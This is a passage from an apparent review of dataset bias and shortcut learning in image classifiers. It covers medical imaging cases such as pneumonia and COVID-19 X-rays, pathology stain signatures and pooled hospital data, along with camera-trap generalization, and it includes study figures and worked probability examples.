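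*What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) argues that the tests missed an important trace, the original size of the image. Software resizes all images to the same dimensions before training, and the result depends on their original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou generated meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and gave 1,000 of them to each of three trained networks. Each network assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. In another test, the researchers shrank all images to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarged them again before training, which cut accuracy from about 85% to about 70%.

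They then tried to measure differences in content alone. They clustered the images into three groups using embeddings from DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels. The clusters matched the datasets for only 47% of images. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the datasets differ much less in content than the earlier work suggested.

However, this kind of clustering can miss information that is in the embeddings. Saleknia and Sabokrou used software to increase the resolution of DataComp images, then tried to tell the new versions from the originals. Clustering was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, but a simple classifier trained on the same embeddings was right 77% of the time. They see clustering's failure to separate the versions as an advantage, because both have the same content. But clustering could miss a real difference in content in the same way.

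In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed different kinds of information from the images and trained a new network on what remained. Guessing would again be right 33.3% of the time.

| What remained of the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 82.0% |
| Only fine detail, in gray | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each point | 73.1% |
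| A one-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8% |
| The same pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Only the average color | 48.5% |

The captions contain no pixels, so the original image size is unlikely to explain the 63.8%. Content and technical traces can each identify the source fairly well, and the dispute is about how much each contributes when both are available.

### Brain scans from different studies

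In medicine, researchers often pool scans from several studies to get enough data. Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl (2020), in *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets*, assembled 35,320 brain scans from 17 studies. They trained a classifier to name the study each scan came from, using only part of the two largest studies so that these would not dominate. The classifier received only the volumes and thicknesses of brain regions, which software had measured from the scans and which should depend on anatomy alone. With data mainly from healthy people, it named the correct study 71.5% of the time. Guessing would be right 5.9% of the time, or 7.8% after allowing for the different sizes of the studies.

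Some of this accuracy comes from differences in who took part in each study. One study recruited children, for example, and another mostly people in their seventies. A classifier given only age and sex was right 37.9% of the time. *Quantifying Confounding Bias in Neuroimaging Datasets with Causal Inference* (Wachinger, Gutierrez Becker and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier version of the experiment, with 15 studies. The results were similar, with 73.3% accuracy from the brain measurements and 42.2% from age and sex.

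Differences in volunteers' education or health may explain part of the gap, but scanners clearly contribute too. Wachinger and colleagues cite a 2010 analysis of a large Alzheimer's study that had standardized its scanning procedure across sites. Even there, measured brain volumes for the same person varied roughly ten times more between scanners than between repeated scans on one machine.

### Stains and scanners in pathology

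Pathologists diagnose most cancers by looking at thin slices of tissue under a microscope. A laboratory freezes the tissue or preserves it in formalin and paraffin, then stains it with hematoxylin and eosin. A scanner turns the slide into a digital image. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) describes how hospitals differ at each step, from the recipe and timing of the stains to the calibration of the scanner and the compression of the file. These differences give each hospital's images a recognizable signature.

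Researchers measured this effect in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive with slides from many hospitals. For six types of cancer, they trained networks to identify the hospital that had submitted a slide. The average AUC was between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. A network given only the patients' clinical information averaged 0.623, so differences in the patients' recorded characteristics explain little of the image networks' performance.

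Laboratories can adjust slide colors by computer to make them more alike, a step called stain normalization. Howard and colleagues tried several methods, and with each one the average AUC stayed above 0.85 for every cancer. Normalization reduced some color differences but had little effect on texture differences.

To compare the effects of stain and biology, Howard and colleagues took 69 slides from a single hospital and selected 23 as targets. They varied how many of the targets had an artificial stain and how many came from tumors without estrogen receptors, a difference that is visible in the tissue. When all the targets had the artificial stain, a network identified them perfectly, and the AUC was still 0.934 after the slides were converted to grayscale. The stain largely masked the biological difference, and they conclude that technical differences are the main reason networks can identify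 hospitals. The simulation supports this for their artificial stain, but they did not test compression directly.

*Biased data, biased AI* (2023) found similar signatures in 8,579 slides from more than 140 institutions in the same archive. Features from a network trained on images of everyday objects identified the institution 70% of the time. Features from a network of the same design trained to recognize types of cancer did so more than 86% of the time.

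Pathology now relies heavily on foundation models, large networks that developers train once on huge numbers of slides and then reuse for many tasks. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them by checking which images had the most similar embeddings. In every model except Virchow2, an image's 200 nearest neighbors were more likely to share its medical center than its type of cancer. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarizes this work, for all but one model a classifier could predict an image's medical center from its embedding with 93–99% accuracy.

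The same summary reports a larger test by Kömen and colleagues, who scored 20 foundation models on how far biology outweighs the medical center in their embeddings. The scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and no model was fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69).

Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) tries to reduce it in ten models through additional training and evaluates them on slides from 34 centers. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) proposes using matched acquisitions (images of the same tissue made under different conditions). *HERO* (2026) warns that any model built on a foundation model inherits whatever information about center, scanner or stain the foundation model's embeddings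 contain.

### Why removing the visible marks is not enough

Cropping out the metal markers did not hide the X-ray machine, and adjusting the stains did not hide the hospital. One reason is that many weak clues can add up to strong evidence. Suppose an X-ray comes from hospital A or hospital B, and several traces each give a hint. If the traces are independent within each hospital, Bayes' rule says to multiply their contributions:

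odds of A after seeing the traces = odds of A before × Π P(trace | A) / P(trace | B)

The symbol Π means the product of one factor per trace. Suppose each trace points to the right hospital 60% of the time. A trace that points to A then multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and one that points to B divides them by 1.5. A single trace is weak evidence, but if the hospitals are equally likely at the start and six more traces point to A than to B, the odds are about 11 to 1 in favor of A.

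With 25 such traces, going with the majority identifies the hospital about 85% of the time, and with 101 traces, about 98%. Removing 50 of the 101 only lowers the accuracy to about 93%. In real images, the same scanner setting can affect both brightness and texture, so there are fewer independent clues than traces. Removing one trace can also weaken others. Still, if a developer removes the obvious traces, the rest may be enough to identify the hospital.

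Saleknia and Sabokrou call this the "Whac-a-Mole Dilemma", after the arcade game. A network trained to name the source will use any difference that helps, so if researchers suppress compression traces, it can use image size instead, and then perhaps the shape of the frame. In pathology, Kömen and colleagues combined stain normalization with a correction of the embeddings, but *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that performance still dropped from one medical center to another.

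### Identifying a place is not the same as using it

These experiments show that images contain information about their origin, but that information need not be style. In the two-country example, a model given only the animal could predict the country correctly 90% of the time, by predicting "pasture country" for every cow and "dry country" for every camel. High accuracy at predicting the place can therefore reflect differences in the labels or the core features. Experiments that hold the subject constant, such as the paired photographs, are better evidence of a mark left by the device.

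Even when the mark is a matter of style, a model trained for another task may not use it. Howard and colleagues tested this by training networks to predict 58 characteristics of patients and tumors, and they evaluated each network under two ways of splitting the data. The first allowed slides from the same hospital in both the training and the test data. The second kept all of a hospital's slides on the same side of the split, so learning a hospital's signature could not improve a network's test results.

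The average AUC was 0.069 lower with the hospitals kept apart, but the effect varied widely. For genetic ancestry in breast cancer patients, the AUC fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is close to guessing. Hospitals serve different populations, so a hospital's signature is a useful clue to ancestry. For features with a clear basis in the tissue, such as the grade of head and neck tumors, the AUC fell little or not at all. The slides carried hospital signatures in both cases, but the networks seem to have relied on them mainly when the tissue held little other useful information. But a fall does not prove that a network used the signature, since a real biological link might exist at only one hospital, and some of the mutations studied were so rare that chance could have affected the results.

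Ramos and colleagues found a similar result by controlling the trace themselves. They classified each test photo by the labels of the training photos with the most similar embeddings. When they assigned compression levels to the training photos at random, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when all photos had the same level, even though the encoders could detect the difference. Accuracy changed much more when compression correlated with the label. It rose when only the training photos with the correct label shared the test photo's compression, and fell when only those with wrong labels did.

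## How a place comes to predict the label in a collected dataset

The mark that a hospital or camera leaves on an image helps a model predict the label only if the place is linked to the label. This link can arise in four ways. The thing being predicted may be more common in some places than in others, as species and diseases often are. Patients may end up in different places, such as a ward or an emergency department, because of their condition. Dataset makers may collect each class from a different source. Annotators in different places may apply different standards.

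However the link between place and label arose, it remains in the dataset after conditions change. A hospital can replace its scanner and an epidemic can end, but the dataset still has the proportions in which its examples were collected.

### Three hospital systems with different rates of pneumonia

The simplest regional difference is which animals live in a place. A camera trap in Kenya may photograph a wild zebra, but one in Arizona will not, so reddish Kenyan soil in a picture is evidence of a zebra. Disease rates can also vary by place. In *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis*, Kooi (2022) imagines two hospitals with different makes of scanner. More people smoke near one of them, so lung nodules associated with smoking are more common in its scans, and the traces its scanner leaves in the images predict the nodules.

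Several of these causes can act together in real data. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

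Zech and colleagues think the thirtyfold difference in pneumonia rates came from which patients were imaged and how the images were labeled, not from a difference that large between New Yorkers and other people. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff wheel to inpatients who are too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The Indiana images all came from outpatients. In Indiana, people read the radiologists' reports and assigned the labels by hand. At the other two sites, software extracted the labels from the reports, and the Mount Sinai software counted an image as positive even if the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The researchers lacked the patient details needed to say how much each difference contributed.

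Where an X-ray was taken can help predict its label even within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of the portable X-rays from inpatient wards were positive for pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images the hospital stored with inverted colors, so that air looked white. A network trained to tell the two departments apart classified all 6,254 test images correctly. The researchers noticed the inverted colors only when they looked through the images by hand.

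Where regional differences or routing link a place to a label, that link also exists outside the dataset. A patient in a Mount Sinai ward is more likely to have pneumonia, and a doctor there can reasonably take that into account. But when collectors take each class from a different source, the link between source and label exists only in their dataset.

### COVID-19: sick patients from one source, everyone else from another

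In 2020, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. COVID-19 images were scarce, so researchers often combined a small collection of them with an older archive of other chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a dataset the same way to find out what such networks learn.

The COVID-positive images came from GitHub-COVID, a repository of 408 X-rays from 262 patients, copied from figures in scientific publications and from websites. The negative images were the 112,120 X-rays in the NIH archive, all from one American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources, such as cropping or the style of the lettering, was therefore also a difference between positive and negative images.

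In a news article by the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where the three worked, Janizek calls this worst-case confounding. The source determines the label, so corr(Y, C) = 1, and the product formula for two places becomes

corr(Y, S) = 1 × corr(C, S)

Label and style are then as strongly correlated as source and style. The dataset has no COVID-19 patients from the NIH archive and no healthy people from GitHub-COVID, so recognizing the source is enough to label every image correctly. Janizek says that the usual techniques for reducing such associations do not work when the association is perfect. Robot demonstrations pooled from many laboratories can come close to a perfect association between laboratory and task if each laboratory records only its own tasks.

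DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset from sources that seemed more alike. Both came from the region of Valencia in Spain, and the same research team had published them. PadChest supplied 96,270 negative images from a single hospital, and BIMCV-COVID-19+ supplied 1,596 positive images from several hospitals. The researchers trained networks on each dataset and tested them on new images from the same sources and on images from the other dataset. DeGrave and colleagues report these AUCs:

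| Training data | New images, same sources | Images from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub-COVID and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Two Valencian collections | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing when tested on the other dataset, and the second lost about 60%. The researchers had expected sources from a single region to cause less trouble. The direction of the X-ray beam is one likely reason these sources did not. The beam passed through the patient from front to back in 58.1% of the Valencian COVID-19 images but in only 4.7% of the negative ones. Hospitals often use this view for patients too ill for the standard position.

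DeGrave and colleagues checked two other possible causes of the gap. The first was the size of the network, but simpler models showed the same gap. The second was that the COVID-19 images in scientific publications might show more obvious disease than those from Valencia, where laboratory tests had determined the labels. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Valencian image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

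### What the COVID-19 networks relied on

DeGrave and colleagues then made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a network's prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the markers that radiographers use to show left and right, arrows left over from published figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

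Next, they trained generative adversarial networks to redraw negative images to look like COVID-19 images, and vice versa. When adding COVID-19, the networks made the lungs cloudier, which is a genuine sign of the disease. But the networks also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The original classifiers reliably assigned the redrawn images to the new class.

Saliency maps and redrawn images only suggest what a network uses, so the researchers also edited individual X-rays. They swapped the left-right markers between one positive and one negative image. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the negative image and stayed at about 99% for the positive one. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the probability from about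 0.001% to just under 1%. As a control, the researchers made 1,000 random changes of the same size to each image, and almost none had as large an effect.

Even the results on the other dataset may be too favorable, because some shortcuts work in both. Networks trained to recognize a patient's sex or the direction of the beam had AUCs of at least 0.949 on images from the other dataset. If either feature is linked to COVID-19 in both datasets, a model can use it and still pass an external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

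*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports a similar problem in a network that had an AUC of 1.00 on sources it had seen in training and 0.38 on others. An AUC below 0.5 means that the network ranked most pairs of patients the wrong way round. When both classes came from the same hospital system, the AUCs were 0.96 and 0.63. This is an improvement, but the network still seems to have relied mostly on traces of the source.

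*Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study from Lombardy, notes that most published papers took their COVID-negative images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five in Guangzhou. If the COVID-19 patients are adults, a network can do well by telling adults from children. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that sharpness and contrast differed between the classes in COVIDx, an open dataset that computer scientists had compiled, but found no such differences in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. One of those three was BIMCV, the Valencian project whose positive images DeGrave and colleagues had combined with negatives from PadChest. Curating one source carefully evidently does not help much if the other class comes from somewhere else.

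Few of these models seem to have reached patients. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review that found no clinically viable models a year into the pandemic, and gives shortcut learning as a major reason. DeGrave told the Allen School that several hospitals had installed one such model, COVID-Net, but that it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

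### Why a random split hides the dependence

The COVID-19 networks did almost perfectly on held-out images because those images came from the same two sources as the training images. Similarly, a rule that labels green pictures "cow" and beige ones "camel" is correct about 86% of the time on any random sample from the two countries in the earlier example.

Won et al. (2025), in *SpurBreast*, write that researchers usually split data at random to prevent spurious correlations. A random split makes it unlikely that the training and test sets differ much by chance, but it also copies any correlation already in the data into both sets. In their own dataset of breast scans, Won et al. deliberately linked a feature such as ethnicity to the presence of a tumor in the training and validation sets, but not in the test set. A model that uses the link then does well in validation and much worse in the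 test.

Keeping each patient's images on one side of the split does not solve the problem either. Zech and colleagues did this when they trained a network on pooled images from Mount Sinai and NIH.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did better on the two hospitals together than on either one alone because of how AUC is calculated. AUC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. In the pooled data, 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the images without it came from NIH. In about 73% of all pairs, the image with pneumonia was from Mount Sinai and the other was from NIH. A model gets all of these pairs right if it gives Mount Sinai images higher scores. When Zech and colleagues ignored the images and ranked patients only by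 hospital, the AUC was 0.861.

The network's own result can be reconstructed in the same way. Suppose a model always ranks Mount Sinai images above NIH images, and within each hospital does exactly as well as the pooled network did. Its AUC on the pool would be

0.73 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.805 + 0.07 × 0.733 ≈ 0.93

where 0.18 and 0.07 are the shares of pairs in which both patients were at Mount Sinai or both at NIH. In the remaining 2% of pairs, the sick patient was at NIH and the model gets the order wrong. The impressive figure of 0.931 thus requires no better reading of lungs than the 0.805 and 0.733 within the hospitals. Networks trained on one hospital alone did about as well there, with 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH.

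Pooling did not clearly harm this network's performance in Indiana, where the networks trained on a single hospital had AUCs of 0.725 and 0.756. The main problem was that the random split overestimated how well the network would do elsewhere. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every set but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

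| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the rates became more unequal, the network did better on new images from the same two hospitals and worse on images from Indiana. A developer who compared the five sets by their internal results would choose the one that led to the lowest AUC in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, but the internal results leave little doubt that the networks were using the difference between the hospitals.

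### When a second hospital makes the model worse

Developers often add data from another hospital because they want a model that works in more places. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this practice on four public chest X-ray collections: MIMIC, CheXpert, the NIH archive and PadChest. They used nine labels, including one for any disease and one for no finding.

| Label | MIMIC | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest |
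|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 6.82% | 2.43% | 1.31% | 4.84% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 17.05% | 12.38% | 2.51% | 9.15% |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 11.83% | 26.01% | 2.11% | 1.23% |
| Effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 23.18% | 40.28% | 11.94% | 5.99% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 20.11% | 15.47% | 10.33% | 5.50% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lungs) | 4.19% | 9.25% | 4.66% | 0.31% |
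| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 4.67% | 6.81% | 4.19% | 1.56% |
| No finding | 34.76% | 8.98% | 53.65% | 36.12% |
| Any disease | 50.73% | 70.35% | 28.04% | 23.03% |
| Number of images | 243,000 | 192,000 | 113,000 | 100,000 |

The frequency of every label varies between the collections. Pneumothorax, for example, is about 30 times as common in CheXpert as in PadChest. Pooling any two collections therefore creates a correlation between hospital and disease, though it can be fairly weak. For pneumonia in MIMIC and NIH, the correlation is only about 0.12, compared with 0.8 between country and animal in the cow example. This is partly because pneumonia is rare, and an image from MIMIC is still five times as likely to show it as one from NIH.

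Compton and colleagues trained one network on images from a single hospital and another on images from that hospital and a second one. They tested both networks on both hospitals. For each disease label, they divided the test images into four groups (with and without the disease at each hospital) and recorded the lowest of the four accuracies, called the worst-group accuracy. Adding the second hospital's images lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test favored adding them, since the first network had not been trained on any images from that hospital.

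Compton and colleagues compared groups of images to find out whether the networks were using the hospital as a shortcut. For pneumonia in MIMIC and NIH, the shortcut would be the rule "pneumonia if the image is from MIMIC, healthy if it is from NIH". This rule is right for MIMIC patients with pneumonia and NIH patients without it, whose images they call the shortcut group, and wrong for the rest, the leftover group. Better recognition of the disease should not harm either group, but a network that starts to use the rule should improve on the shortcut group and get worse on the leftover group. This happened in 37 of the 47 cases where worst-group accuracy fell. In 44 of the 47, the group with the lowest accuracy belonged to the leftover group.

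Adding a hospital also adds images, which might have masked some of the harm. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison after randomly cutting the two-hospital set to the size of the original. Worst-group accuracy then fell in 51% of cases.

Worst-group accuracy is imperfect evidence for shortcuts because it also depends on how readily a network diagnoses disease. Adding data from a hospital with few sick patients could make the network diagnose disease less often overall, so it would miss more sick patients even if it ignored which hospital they came from. Compton and colleagues found that for most diseases the results were worse when the disease was rarer in the added hospital, which could reflect either a shortcut or this overall drop in diagnoses. The opposite changes in the shortcut and leftover groups are better evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict disease.

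The effect also depended on the disease. Adding data from a second hospital almost always helped with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) but often hurt with pneumonia, though the rates of both diseases vary widely. Compton and colleagues suggest that cardiomegaly is easier to see, so the network relies less on signs of which hospital took the image. The median worst-group accuracy was 0.36 for cardiomegaly and 0.16 for pneumonia.

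The hospital was very easy to recognize. The researchers trained networks to identify it from a small square cut from the center of the image, and the smallest squares excluded any lettering at the edges.

| Width of the square, in pixels | Correct hospital out of four |
|---|---|
| 224 (whole image) | 99.9% |
| 64 | 97.4% |
| 32 | 90.4% |
| 16 | 79.6% |
| 8 | 73.0% |

An 8-by-8 square covers about 0.1% of the image, and guessing which of the four datasets it came from would be right 25% of the time. From the same square, a network could tell MIMIC and CheXpert from NIH and PadChest 99.6% of the time. Networks trained only to detect disease also picked up this information. A simple classifier could use their embeddings to tell any of the hospitals apart almost perfectly, even hospitals that were not in the training data. The same embeddings gave only 70–80% accuracy on the disease. Compton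 and colleagues expect similar results with other kinds of scan, and mention that researchers had already inferred hospital variables from hip X-rays.

### Mixed results from balancing

If different disease rates create the link between hospital and label, making the rates equal should remove it. Compton and colleagues equalized them by discarding healthy patients from the hospital where the disease was rarer. For pneumonia in MIMIC and NIH, this would discard about 81% of the NIH images.

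Balancing usually helped where pooling had hurt. In 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had hurt, the balanced pair of hospitals gave better worst-group accuracy than the unbalanced pair, but only 33 of those 45 also beat the network trained on a single hospital. In the 61 cases where pooling had not hurt, balancing made the result worse 26 times, probably because it removed so many images. Overall, the balanced pair did worse than the single hospital in 27% of cases. This fell to 16% when the researchers kept the amount of data equal, so the lost images explain only part of the problem.

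Balancing can also fail for a theoretical reason. It makes disease and hospital independent across the whole dataset, but not necessarily among images that look the same. The image is a collider, meaning that both the disease and the hospital's equipment influence it. Suppose a faint haze over the lungs can come from either pneumonia or an old scanner. If the network detects that the scanner is new, the haze indicates pneumonia. Information about the hospital therefore still helps with diagnosis, even though pneumonia is equally common in both hospitals. The relationship the network learns between haze and pneumonia may not hold at a third hospital.

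Compton and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that balancing can fail when the image does not fully reveal the hospital. In their results, balancing failed most often for atelectasis, and the embeddings of the atelectasis networks identified the hospital 93% of the time, compared with 99% for networks trained on other diseases. This is consistent with the theory, but the evidence comes from only one disease.

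### The Data Addition Dilemma

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied the same decision with patient records instead of images. Their models predicted which intensive care patients would die, using data from 12 American hospitals. Adding records from one hospital raised the AUC at a second by 0.08 but lowered it at a third by 0.01.

They explain such results as a trade-off between having more data and having less suitable data. Suppose a developer has n₁ records that closely resemble the patients the model will serve, then adds records from a less similar hospital until there are n in total. If distances between datasets simply averaged, the distance between training data and future patients would be

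d(n) = (n₁/n) × d₁ + (1 − n₁/n) × d₂

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances for the two hospitals. With 1,000 records at distance 0.1 and 9,000 more at distance 0.5, the distance rises from 0.1 to 0.46. Real measures of distance do not average so neatly, but Shen and colleagues prove that an added source can increase the distance under certain conditions.

One practical suggestion is to train a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart, and to prefer hospitals whose records it cannot easily distinguish. At one hospital, adding the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. The measure is only a rough guide, since its correlation with the change in AUC when a model moved between hospitals was −0.30. Adding the three most similar hospitals also had inconsistent effects on worst-group accuracy, raising it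 from 0.583 to 0.833 at one hospital but reducing it from 0.750 to 0.500 at another, though the patient groups were small.

A follow-up, *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026), had less success when it tried to improve predictions for particular ethnic groups by choosing which hospitals' data to add. Adding hospitals with many patients from the group did not reliably help, and neither did adding hospitals where the group's patients resembled those at the test hospital. At one test hospital, adding data from any other hospital improved accuracy for white and Black patients but reduced it for patients recorded as "Other".

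Tan and colleagues identify differing base rates as the main barrier. Accuracy was low for groups in which the share of positive predictions was far from the share of positive cases. This relationship is partly true by definition. If a model predicts death for 30% of a group and 10% die, at least 20% of its predictions for that group must be wrong. More informatively, accuracy for minority groups tended to improve when added data reduced this mismatch.

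Neither study tested for shortcuts directly, so they are weaker evidence about spurious correlations than the X-ray experiments. But they show that a second source of data can make a model perform worse even when the data contains no images that a scanner could mark.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

If a label and a style feature are independent, their correlation in a sample of n examples typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, so a chance correlation shrinks as the dataset grows. When a common cause links them, the correlation instead approaches a nonzero value. For the two countries with cows and camels, that value is 0.72, and the sample correlation typically differs from it by about 0.69/√n.

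| Number of pictures | Typical correlation by chance | Correlation with the two countries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.72 ± 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.72 ± 0.007 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.72 ± 0.0007 |

Collecting more pictures from the same countries in the same proportions therefore only makes the estimate of the spurious correlation more precise. To change the correlation, the collectors have to change the mix of countries. Adding the semi-arid ranching country, for example, cut it to 0.35. Shen and colleagues cite studies of a similar problem in election polls and vaccine-uptake surveys, where a biased way of choosing respondents became more misleading as the sample grew.

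Discarding examples at random does not help either, because it leaves the proportions unchanged. *Beyond Pooling* (2026) compares pooling, random subsampling and matching, which selects comparable examples from each site. It finds that with a finite number of sites, the error from pooling or subsampling can be arbitrarily large, whereas matching comes with a guarantee.

More data can still reduce a model's reliance on the correlation, even if the correlation stays the same. Jones and colleagues note that when groups differ only in how common a disease is, the resulting bias may disappear with unlimited data. This is plausible if the disease is unmistakable in the image, because knowing the hospital then adds nothing to the diagnosis. But Zech and colleagues point out that an X-ray alone cannot establish pneumonia, because doctors also need the patient's symptoms and history. The hospital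 therefore remains a useful clue in the pooled data, however many X-rays the developers collect.

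## What a trained model learns, and how it fails in new places

In the pooled photographs from the pasture country and the dry country, ground color helps identify the animal. Ordinary training minimizes the average error on these photographs, so it favors a model that uses ground color.

Suppose many of the animals are distant or half hidden. In both countries, 80% of the camels look like camels in the picture, but so do 20% of the cows. A camel-like shape therefore favors "camel" by 4 to 1. Green ground favors "cow" by 860 to 140, or about 6.1 to 1. Cows and camels are equally common in the pool. If shape and background are also independent for each animal, Bayes' rule gives the answer for a camel-like shape on green ground:

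odds of a cow = 1 × 6.14 × 1/4 = 1.54

probability of a cow = 1.54 / 2.54 = 0.61

The counts also show that "cow" is the best answer in this training mix for an animal on green ground, even when it looks more like a camel. Of the 860 cows on green ground, 172 look like camels, as do 112 of the 140 camels there. A model that labels all 284 of these animals as cows makes 112 mistakes, while one that labels them by shape makes 172.

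In this pool, color is more reliable than shape, so the rule with the fewest errors uses color whenever the two conflict. The table compares this rule with one that uses only shape, assuming that cows and camels are equally common everywhere.

| Rule | Training mix | New place, background unrelated to animal | New place, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule for the training mix | 86% | 50% | 14% |
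| Shape only | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The probability of 0.61 is also an average over two countries. In the pasture country, 69% of the camel-like shapes on green ground are cows, but in the dry country only 3% are. The average is close to 69% because most of the green pictures come from the pasture country.

Training usually minimizes a penalty that depends on the probability the network gives to the correct label. The average penalty on the pool is 0.72 bits for the best model that uses only shape, 0.58 for the best that uses only color, and 0.45 for the best that uses both. In a new place where the background is unrelated to the animal, the penalty for the model that uses both rises to 1.10 bits. A model that always answered "50% cow" would have a lower penalty, 1 bit.

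### Twenty cameras in the American Southwest

Wildlife cameras offer a real test of this problem because each one photographs different animals against the same background. Beery and colleagues picked 20 camera positions at random from the American Southwest and collected 57,868 images, which experts had sorted into 15 classes of animal or marked as empty. Staying within one region kept the species and plants similar from camera to camera, so the task was to recognize familiar animals in front of unfamiliar backgrounds.

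Ten cameras supplied the training images. The researchers trained on pictures from even days and tested on pictures from odd days, since splitting at a single date would have mixed in the effects of changing seasons. Nine other cameras supplied only test images, and the last one helped to decide when to stop training. The network had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. These are its error rates on images that contained an animal:

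| Test images | Cameras seen in training | Unseen cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Images cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |
| Cropped, counting a burst as correct if any frame was | 5.52% | 12.06% |

In every row, error more than doubled at the unseen cameras. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so Beery and colleagues doubt that it explains the difference. But each camera had its own mix of species, so a model could use the background to guess the animal.

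Adding more pictures from the same cameras barely improved accuracy at unseen cameras, which was 80.6% with a quarter of the available crops, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. By another estimate, a class needed about 10,000 training examples to match, at unseen cameras, the error rate it reached with 500 at familiar ones. Raising the number of training cameras from two to ten also made little difference, though the researchers expected that many more than ten would narrow the gap between familiar and unseen cameras.

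Detecting an animal transferred better to new cameras than identifying it. On single frames, a detector's score for drawing a box around the animal (mean average precision, out of 100) fell from about 77 at familiar cameras to about 71 at new ones. With a burst of frames, the detector scored about 85 at both.

The network in the study named 59% of the full images correctly at cameras that were not in its training data, which it could hardly have done if it had learned only backgrounds. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) therefore goes too far when it describes the study as showing that models associate species with backgrounds, vegetation and lighting "rather than with the animals themselves". Cropping cut the gap between familiar and new cameras from 22 percentage points to 11, which suggests that the background accounts for much of it. But cropping also enlarges the animal, and a crop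 still shows some of the ground, the camera's angle and the type of flash. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, which used this dataset and two others, likewise found that removing the background halved the error in new locations.

### Moving to new locations since 2018

Newer models have narrowed the accuracy gap between familiar and new cameras but haven't closed it. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) trained and tested several on cropped images from the same dataset. Most build on CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from pairs of images and captions and can label a picture by comparing it with a text description of each option. The best of them, WildCLIP, was right 91.7% of the time at familiar cameras and 84.5% at new ones, so its error rate nearly doubled.

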